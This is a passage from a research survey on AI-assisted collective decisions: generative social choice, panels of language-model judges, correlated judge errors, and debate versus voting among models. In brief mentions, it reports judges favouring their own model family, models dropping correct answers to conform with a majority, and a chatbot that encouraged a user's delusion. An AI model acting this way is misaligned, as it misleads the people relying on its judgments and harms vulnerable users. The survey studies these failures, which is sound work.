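The guarantee holds if the model drafts and predicts perfectly. To see why, suppose 20 people would all give some statement at least a 5, yet all received statements they rate below 5. At the start of the round in which the first of them dropped out, all 20 were still there, so the search could have found their statement. Whatever it chose instead must also have had at least 20 ratings of 5 or more, and everyone who dropped out in that round must have given it at least a 5. That includes the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption. However,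 this proves only that at least one of the 20 gets a statement they rate 5 or higher, and the other 19 could still receive statements they rate below 5.

### A slate on abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 with 100 US residents, who described their views on abortion in detail and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers first checked the predictions by hiding one of each person's ratings and having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, predict it from the person's answers and the other four ratings. The average error was 0.93 points. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted which of them had rated it higher 83% of the time, so its predictions reflected more than how popular each statement was.

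The method then produced a slate of five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth combined discomfort about abortion with support for making it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| Result | Generative social choice | One GPT-4o prompt |
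|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The right-hand column shows a slate that GPT-4o wrote after reading all the answers, with no voting procedure, and it did almost as well. A group has a shared complaint if all its members would rate the same statement from the other slate at or above a given level, and all rated the statement assigned to them below that level. The complaint breaks the guarantee only if the group has at least 20 members, so neither slate failed this test, though the test covered only the statements on the two slates. The assignment also makes both methods look better, because people were matched with statements after their ratings were known.

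The people whose votes GPT-4o predicted never saw the final slate, so the pilot shows that the slate represented a similar sample well but does not directly test the predictions that produced it. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on both the slate and statements by other participants, and that the slate be adopted only if these votes show no violation of the guarantee.

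### When the predictions are off

The proof assumes perfect predictions, which no language model makes. In a later paper, also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee holds without them. Suppose each predicted rating is off by at most β points, and people may rate a drafted statement up to δ points below the drafting model's target. Then no large enough group can share a complaint about a shortfall of more than 2β + δ points. The prediction error counts twice because it can make a good statement look worse and a poor one look better. If the drafting model also misses some of a statement's potential supporters, a group has to be larger before the guarantee covers it.

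No procedure that relies on equally inaccurate ratings can guarantee a smaller shortfall. The β in the formula is the largest error. The average error in the abortion study was close to one point. If the largest error were only two points, the guarantee would still allow a shortfall of four points on a scale from 0 to 6. In simulations with artificial opinions, the procedure did much better than this worst case.

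The later version also lets the user limit the total number of words. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view must fill nine-tenths of the slate, so a reader can see how common it is. Boehmer and colleagues tested this version on drug reviews and on suggestions from Bowling Green residents. It got higher average scores than four simpler methods on every dataset, but GPT-4o both wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, gave the scores. None of the reviewers or residents rated the slates, so the 2024 pilot remains the better evidence of how people judge them.

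### Seven minutes of questions before a discussion

AI can also help people deliberate without predicting anyone's vote. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people in the United States discuss one of three policies by text, in 391 groups of three. One policy was work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, all participants read a neutral briefing. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video.

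A language model scored each message on how well it justified its position, respected counterarguments and worked towards agreement, among other qualities. Groups that talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting alone in writing produced no detectable improvement over the video and left people with slightly more extreme positions.

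The benefit rose to 0.38 in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions did not differ. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported somewhat more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone. They also changed their minds earlier, but by the end their opinions had moved no further than anyone else's. The chatbot therefore doesn't seem to have steered people towards positions they wouldn't otherwise have reached.

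Gemma 4 acted as the chatbot and also scored the discussions, so participants may have picked up habits of argument from it that it then scored highly. This is less of a worry because Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The study measured the quality of discussion, and better discussion need not lead to a better decision. Everyone in a group also received the same preparation, but in a public forum most people would probably skip it.

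The trial suggests a cheap way to prepare real participants when a developer wants a mini-public to write rules for a chatbot, but deliberation would still cost too much to repeat for every training example.

### From choosing a statement to training a model

These experiments show that predicted votes can help choose among drafts when the model has a good account of each person's views on the question. Participants in the Habermas Machine study had written about the same question minutes earlier, and those in the abortion study typically spent 26 minutes on their answers. Modelled juries and simulated mini-publics are usually based on less information about people's views.

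The predicted votes also had limited influence. Both DeepMind systems used them to choose among 16 drafts, and participants then judged the winners. The researchers trained their language models on statements that real people had rated highly, not on predicted votes. Training a chatbot on predicted votes would give those votes far more influence, and training can magnify errors in the predictions. None of these studies trained a chatbot this way, and none bound anyone to the result, so they don't show whether people on the losing side would accept it.

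*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* comes closer to this use by holding elections among a chatbot's possible answers. Its predicted ballots ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the jurors' true preferences 86% to 91% of the time. But those jurors were simulated, with preferences the researchers defined, so the figures don't measure how well the method would predict real people's preferences. A direct test would be to train one chatbot on a group's predicted votes and another on the same people's actual votes, then ask those people which gives better answers.

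## Panels of language models as juries

A language-model panel collects votes from the models themselves, whereas the Habermas Machine used a model to predict people's votes. Developers mostly use these panels to evaluate answers that would take people too long to read.

Each model on the panel, called a judge, receives a prompt with grading instructions, the user's question and the answer to grade. The prompt may also contain a reference answer, or a second answer for comparison. The judges reply separately, for example with "correct" or a score from 1 to 5, and a program takes the majority verdict or the average score. When judges compare two answers, developers often ask twice, reversing the order the second time, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

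### From one large judge to several small ones

Older grading programs checked whether an answer contained the expected words, so they could mark a correct date wrong because the day came before the month. Developers then began using GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, as a grader, but it was expensive and tended to favour answers from its own model family. Verga and colleagues tried a panel of three cheaper models: Command R from Cohere (the researchers' own company), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI.

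They compared each judge with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each grader marks 80% of answers as correct, they would agree on 68% by chance. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.69. The table shows kappa on three sets of factual questions.

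| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets, at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to the one on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.82 for GPT-4). GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while users ranked that version fourth.

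GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's lead over its best member was also small, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better. The panel's main advantage was consistency, because the best single judge varied by task and a developer could not know in advance which to pick.

### Nine judges worth two votes

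A majority vote improves on individual judges only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for a panel of nine judges from seven model families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error if it differed from the label most of them chose.

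The effective number of votes comes from a formula in survey statistics:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if both are always wrong on the same items. To derive the formula, suppose each judge's error has variance v. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n, while the average of k errors with correlation φ has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

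On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges would count as 1.95, so the other four add less than a quarter of an effective vote. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated panels whose members had the real judges' error rates but voted independently. The error rates depended on the correct label and on the item's difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the human raters disagreed. In the table, the shortfall is the gap between the simulated and real panels, in percentage points. The last row shows a separate test on RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

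| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it everywhere else. This is compatible with Verga and colleagues' results, because a panel can beat its typical member without beating its best one. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. A developer with no labelled examples can't tell which judge is best, so a panel still protects against choosing a bad one. With a few hundred labels, the developer might do better to find the best judge and use it alone.

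On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Judges whose errors were independent would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who sends only split votes to human reviewers would therefore miss these errors.

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy with other ways of combining the judges' votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone and weights the judges accordingly. Another method weights each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers for some items. Neither recovered more than 11% of the lost accuracy on any dataset, and Dawid–Skene made the MNLI result worse. Weights that also accounted for the correlations recovered 21% of the lost accuracy on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

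Using models from different companies helped little. Errors by two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

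Human raters made more varied errors than the models did. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. Kohli drew the labels at random from the hundred for each item, which treats raters as interchangeable, so the estimate can't show whether some groups of people repeatedly make the same mistakes.

### Errors that a third of people shared

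Kohli's measure treats the human majority as correct. If 55 people say that one sentence implies another and 45 say that it leaves the question open, a judge that sides with the 45 is counted as wrong, even if its reasons are good. The measure therefore can't distinguish judges that share a justified minority view from judges that share a mistake.

Disagreement among the human raters affects a good part of the MNLI result. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the raters had given the answer that Kohli counts as the panel's mistake. On 22 of those items, no label had the support of half the raters. But the judges' errors also overlapped on clear cases. The nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of raters agreed, and the low figure for RewardBench does not depend on a vote among raters.

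Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoided the problem by comparing the panel's votes with the whole spread of human labels. Suppose 60% of raters call a joke harmless, 30% call it mildly offensive and 10% call it demeaning. A group's error is the sum of the squared differences between its vote shares and these figures. The average error is 0.54 for one randomly chosen rater and 0.54/m for m of them. A panel that unanimously votes "harmless" has an error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26 however many judges it has, so it represents opinion on this joke about as well as two random raters.

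On Kohli's three datasets, a panel of 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 random human raters. The researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind could raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. By Kohli's measure, the same 32 judges amounted to about two effective votes. Counting minority opinions makes the panel look somewhat better, but it still reproduces the human spread less well than four random raters would.

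### An examiner whom no model agreed with

Sometimes no model on a panel shares an expert's minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and models all received the question, the official marking rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

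In three of the 15 answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the case. The marking rules do not cover this. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable, while B and C treated it as good. The table shows the examiners' marks out of ten alongside those of three of the models.

| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
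|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers average marks in or near the range used by B and C, and three gave averages between that range and A's marks. No model consistently marked as A did. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close on average, by giving two answers very low marks and the other 5.5.

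Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with the average expert, which here works against anyone who marks like A. The examiners' average for these three answers is about 5.1. A judge that reproduced A's marks would average 1.3, or 3.7 points below that, while one that reproduced B's would average 6.7, or 1.6 points above it. The best match would be a judge that gave about 5, a mark none of the examiners gave.

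Choosing a panel for high internal agreement has the same effect. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried every group of three from the three examiners and three models in the table. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, groups with A scored at most 0.49 and groups without A scored at least 0.63, so a developer who picked the most consistent group would leave A out.

Selection can't explain why A's reading is absent from these 26 models, because the researchers did not run a selection contest between judges and no model shared that reading to begin with. The evidence comes from one examiner's marks on three answers to one question, so it can't show whether many Thai lawyers would side with A. It does show that models can agree closely because a reasonable reading is missing. On all 15 answers, the three models in the table scored 0.77 for agreement and the examiners scored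 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73.

Kohli's judges were models from 2024 and 2025. The Thai study included the newer GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus, and both gave the disputed answers high marks, so the convergence was not confined to older or weaker models. These results don't show how the models of late 2026 would behave, but greater accuracy alone would not make their errors independent. Kohli's panel was most accurate on RewardBench, where it also had the fewest effective votes.

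### Grading diagnoses, replies and database code

Despite these problems, panels can be useful when their task is narrow and someone has checked them against experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ten models' diagnoses of patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists wrote reference diagnoses for 300 cases. Giving each model diagnosis four scores required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for the specialists, so a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the diagnoses against the specialists' references.

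For each case, the specialists also scored one randomly chosen model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. The judges were about a point stricter than the specialists on average. Bassett and colleagues used the 300 expert scores, plus 30 for the hospital's own diagnoses, to fit a curve for each judge that converts its raw scores into the scores specialists would tend to give. The curve never falls as the raw score rises, so it corrects a judge that is too strict but not one that ranks a dangerous diagnosis above a safe one.

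A second panel of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses to show how closely people agree on them. The table shows the rank correlation with the first specialists' scores, where 1 means the same order.

| What they scored | Language-model panel, 300 cases | Second human panel, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
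| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The models agreed with the first specialists more closely than a second panel of specialists did. With only 30 cases, though, the true value of a correlation measured at 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. The second panel, like the models, did not see the patients' records, so its scores don't show how specialists with full information would have graded.

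All three judges were also among the ten models under test. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that a judge favoured its own diagnoses, probably in part because the judges had a reference diagnosis to compare against. Agreement with experts is a good check on a panel only to the extent that the experts are right, and the specialists' reference could be wrong. When the most senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the models' shared diagnosis differed most from the reference, the results favoured the models.

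*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* tested a panel of language models on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Clinicians helped write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply encourages a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people and three models then answered these questions for 64 replies. One user believed that hostile forces were after their magical powers, and the chatbot advised them to build a protective barrier.

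The two human raters answered independently, with a kappa of 0.80, then settled their differences to produce a reference set. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 against that set, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. The majority vote scored 0.74, so adding two weaker judges did not improve on Gemini alone. The panel was nearly perfect at spotting a missing referral (0.97) but poor at judging whether a reply had embellished a delusion (0.34), and a safety test would need both. The raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that the panel judged as a psychiatrist would.

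Some developers care more about whether a panel blocks bad outputs than about its overall accuracy. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) studied this use of panels for database queries, which language models now write from plain requests such as a list of customers who spent more than average. A wrong query can run without an error and return wrong figures, so the researchers accepted a query only if every judge on the panel called it correct. They formed every possible panel from the six best of 15 open models and had each panel judge 492 queries that the same six models had written. They checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten test databases and comparing the results with those of a query written by a person.

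Adding judges to a panel that must be unanimous can only make it stricter, and the benefit depends on whether the judges miss different errors. If three judges each passed 60% of bad queries and erred independently, they would unanimously pass only 22%. In the tests, the best panels of two or three accepted nearly all the good queries but let through a little under 60% of the bad ones, which suggests that the judges' mistakes overlapped heavily. Panels of four or five let through far fewer bad queries but also rejected more good ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews everything the panel rejects. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so their results don't show how much of the improvement a less strict rule would have kept.

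### Choosing judges whose mistakes differ

A developer could reduce overlapping errors by choosing judges that err differently. Halving the average correlation in Kohli's panel, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise its effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Li, Yu and Li tested a simple way to diversify panels of five and seven judges, starting with the most accurate judges and replacing at most two. The swaps made the panels' departures from human opinion 25% to 56% more varied, by one measure, and raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

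The search replaced judges ranked in the top six for individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can help a panel if it is right on some of the items that the stronger judges all get wrong. However, the gains in accuracy are small, and the search relied on human labels to find the swaps.

The best judges may also differ from one item to the next. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, a system that picks a new panel for each answer. It trains a small statistical model for each judge on answers that people have already scored. The model uses features such as the answer's length, vocabulary and topic to predict the probability that the judge's score will be close to the human one. The system then selects the judges with the highest probabilities and averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

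For instance, if the three selected judges have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. In one test, the system learned to avoid using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge long answers, because that model often gave full marks to ones that their sources did not support.

The researchers tested Jury-on-Demand on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, with a pool of ten judges. They measured agreement with human rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. On whether documents supported an answer, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge, 0.58 for a plain average of all ten, and 0.65 for an average with fixed weights fitted to human scores.

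Selecting judges for each item therefore added 0.03 to what fixed weights could achieve here, and more on some other tasks. But what the system learned carried over only partly to subjects missing from its training data, and the system can't help when every judge misjudges an answer. It also favors judges whose scores are close to human scores. If those human scores are averages of experts who disagree, as in the Thai exam, it will keep choosing judges that miss the minority reading.

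### Separating quality from shared bias

Another fix is to keep the same judges but try to estimate the errors they share. Kohli describes one such method, CARE, which models the correlations between judges and reportedly reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. If several judges favor longer answers, for example, such a method would treat their agreement on a long answer as weaker evidence of quality.

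Kohli doubts that this can rescue a panel with about two effective votes, but did not test CARE. The simpler correlation-based weights failed on AlphaNLI, which gives that doubt some support. Any method is also limited in what it can learn from votes alone. If every judge likes a confident tone, and confident answers are often better, the votes look much the same whether the judges are responding to tone or to quality. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, can separate the two.

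### Checking accepted claims against a source

For questions of fact, a developer can give the judges new information instead of reweighting their votes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studied panels that decide whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The true claims came from a public fact-checking dataset, and the false ones were made by changing a number or a name in each. The judges were three small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

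A majority of the judges accepted 42.7% of the claims with altered numbers, and all three accepted 20.1%. When Zhou and Lin counted only the false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9%, about three times the share expected if their errors had been independent. Asking for a source only when the judges disagree can't catch these unanimous errors.

JuryProbe therefore tests a panel in advance on claims already known to be true or false. If the judges accept the same false claims much more often than chance would explain, the system marks the panel as high-risk. From then on, whenever a majority accepts a claim, the same judges must recheck it against a trusted source. The system does not recheck claims that the panel rejects.

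When the sources directly contradicted the altered claims, this method removed every false acceptance, with about half as many extra judgments as checking every claim would have needed. But it accepted only 58% of true claims, because the panel had rejected the rest without sources and those rejections stood. Checking every claim against its source would have accepted all the true ones. The method therefore suits cases where accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one and where sources are hard to find.

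Altered numbers are also easy to catch with the right source. Zhou and Lin ran a harder test on scientific claims, using a simple search program that often failed to find the relevant sentences. Acceptance of false claims still fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims fell too, from 60% to about 30%. Without sources, a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters each, also accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously. When given the full abstracts of the relevant papers, the panel accepted two.

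The advance test was better at flagging unreliable panels than at confirming reliable ones. The only panel it consistently cleared was judging artificial claims that contradicted themselves, so the study doesn't show when agreement about ordinary claims is safe to trust. A panel's test result can also become outdated if the mix of claims changes, and the developer then needs new labelled examples to retest it. The method also works only for questions that a source can settle. No reference work can establish whether a joke about a neighbouring country's stinginess is demeaning, so a developer who wants to know how people would take it still has to ask them.

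## Whether discussion adds anything to a vote among language models

The judges on an ordinary language-model panel never see each other's verdicts. A developer could have them discuss the question first, in case one model's output includes a point missing from the others. But discussion takes more compute than voting, and it can spread a mistake as easily as a correction. Several research teams have tested whether discussion helps by running the same models on the same questions with and without it.

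### Three small models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, used three small models: GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model first answered a question privately and wrote a short justification. One copy of each then joined a simulated chat room, where the three had up to ten rounds to reach agreement. They spoke once per round in random order, in messages of about seven words, to imitate the chats in earlier experiments with people. A model saw another's answer only if that model mentioned it in the chat. Nearly every group reached agreement. In most of the experiments, each model then answered privately again and could keep its old answer, adopt the group's or give a new one.

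One task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a glass jar from a photograph. The 14 photographs each showed between 38 and 589 disks, and 12 groups discussed each one. The error in the table is the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true number, so guessing double the true number counts the same as guessing half. The last column converts this error into the size of a typical miss.

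| Answer | Error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, before discussion | 0.230 | 3.0 times too high or low |
| Average of a group's three first answers | 0.195 | 2.8 times |
| The group's agreed answer | 0.164 | 2.5 times |
| One model, after discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 times |

Discussion produced more accurate answers than a plain average of the same models' first answers, and the models kept the improvement when they answered alone afterwards. They were still poor at the task, and a typical miss for a jar of 200 disks would be an estimate of 80 or 500.

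The models also reviewed 100 papers submitted in 2024 to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had chosen half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. The groups' agreed ratings predicted the conference's decisions better than the average of their first ratings did, but the gain was small, a quarter of a standard deviation. The models' private ratings improved by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

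The models forecast the winners of the 12 first-round groups and the 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. The researchers scored the probability that each source gave to the betting favourite. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Source | 12 group winners | 32 knockout matches | All 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of first forecasts | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
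| Average of agreed forecasts | 0.162 | 0.181 | 0.176 |
| Prediction market | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.165 |

The forecasts the models agreed on did not differ significantly from those of the prediction market, where people bet real money and had far more recent news than the models. However, 44 events are too few to rule out a real difference. Most of the gain from discussion came from the 12 group questions. Each model first answered these by dividing 100% among four teams, but in discussion the models had to agree on one team and one probability, so the change of format may explain part of the gain.

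### Copies, silent exchange and the best member

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the disk task with groups made up of three copies of one model. Discussion among the copies did not improve on the average of their first answers for any of the three models. The same was true on 20 of the conference papers. The copies followed the same procedure as the mixed groups, so the extra computation alone cannot explain why the mixed groups improved.

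In another control condition, each model saw the other two models' disk estimates and revised its own without any conversation. This improved the estimates, but less than discussion did. The models may have learned something from each other's reasons, but they could also revise over several rounds in the chat and only once in the silent condition, so the control does not fully separate the effect of reasons from that of repeated revision.

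Even after discussion, the mixed groups did worse than their best member. Gemini's averaged first answers beat the groups' agreed answers on the disks and the World Cup, and Claude's beat them on the papers. The best model depended on the task, as it did with Verga and colleagues' judges, and Gemini did worse than the mixed groups at judging papers.

### Five copies and a majority vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. They had five copies of one small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then either took a majority vote at once or had the copies read each other's answers and revise their own before voting. The table shows average accuracy and, for debate, gives the best result from the nine versions they tried.

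| Model | Alone | Vote without debate | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 72% | 70% |

The results varied by task. In arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, but two rounds of debate in which every copy saw every answer reduced this to 76%, and a third round reduced it to 67%. On medical exam questions, all nine versions of debate beat Qwen's vote by 1 to 2 points. In one benchmark, the models had to choose which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, which is close to the work of a jury. Both models scored between 44% and 54% with every method, little different from guessing, so these scores provide almost no evidence about whether discussion helps a jury.

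Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why debate adds so little. In their theory, each agent gives some weight of belief to every possible answer, and the probability that it chooses an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has 6 of its 10 units on the right answer, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same beliefs. On average three of them are right, and the agent's new probability is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.6. In general, if the total weight is A, the agent sees N answers and each is right with probability p, then

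expected new probability = (A·p + N·p) / (A + N) = p

During a debate, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A lucky round strengthens the belief and an unlucky one weakens it, but on average it doesn't change. Meanwhile, the agents' errors become more alike, so a majority vote taken after the debate corrects fewer of them.

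This argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. If right answers tend to come with better arguments, and agents can recognise a better argument, debate will favour right answers. To show how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that found the right answer kept it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. But this version only works if someone already knows the right answer. Practical versions, which nudged Qwen's agents towards the majority answer, did better than ordinary debate but, on average, slightly worse than a plain vote.

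Training models to make better use of debate may help more. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), debate raised the score of a group combining two small models, both trained this way, by an average of 5 points across four benchmarks.

### Ending a discussion by vote or by agreement

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ending a discussion. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each given a different expert role, discussed the questions in every condition. On three reasoning benchmarks, ending with a vote scored 13.2 points higher on average than requiring agreement. On three knowledge benchmarks, requiring agreement scored 2.8 points higher.

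The figure of 13.2 overstates voting's advantage. Voting led by only 0.2 points on one reasoning benchmark but by 26.4 on another, a set of murder mysteries. On the mysteries, the small model often failed to follow its instructions when the agents had to agree. A larger version of Llama followed them and showed no such gap.

Kaesberg and colleagues' other experiments bear more directly on whether talking helps. On one reasoning benchmark, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds of talk before the vote. It rose by 3.3 points when every agent had to draft its own answer first, because otherwise the agents tended to refine the first speaker's proposal. Replacing conversation with an exchange of proposed solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. In the disk result, by contrast, talking beat silent exchange, but the agents here were copies with different role descriptions.

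### Giving up a right answer

Models often abandon correct answers when told that other models disagree. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open models by asking each one a question, then asking again after telling it that several other models agreed on a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact. They mostly switched to the group's answer.

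The same tendency lets a model accept a correction when the group is right. The study measured both effects because a model that resists wrong majorities is of little use in a discussion if it also ignores correct ones. Its title refers to the trade-off between the two.

A model's response also depends on which group the other models belong to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority more often when it came from their own group and less often when it came from another. A model may also change its answer without being persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that had switched to a majority's answer still represented the premise behind their original one.

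Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' procedure gave some protection against this. Every model committed to an answer before the chat, the speaking order was random, and no model began by facing a unanimous group. These measures do not help if the other two models share a mistake and both state it early in the chat.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree less when they test similar groups. Choi and colleagues' main tests used copies of one model, and copies did not benefit from discussion in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern for panels of three model judges. When the judges were alike, requiring consensus gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods tested, but discussion was useful with a more diverse panel.

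Mixing models does not always help. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among different models of similar size mostly did not beat debates among copies of the best one. This fits the disk result, where the mixed groups improved on their own average but did worse than Gemini.

The task matters because a vote corrects some kinds of error better than others. In arithmetic, models that make mistakes can give many different wrong answers, so the right answer easily gets the most votes. On the disk task, the models tended to err together. Averaging three independent estimates with no common bias would have cut the error from 0.230 to about 0.077, but it fell only to 0.195. Shared errors are also why Kohli's nine judges amounted to about two effective votes. Voting leaves more of these errors for discussion to correct.

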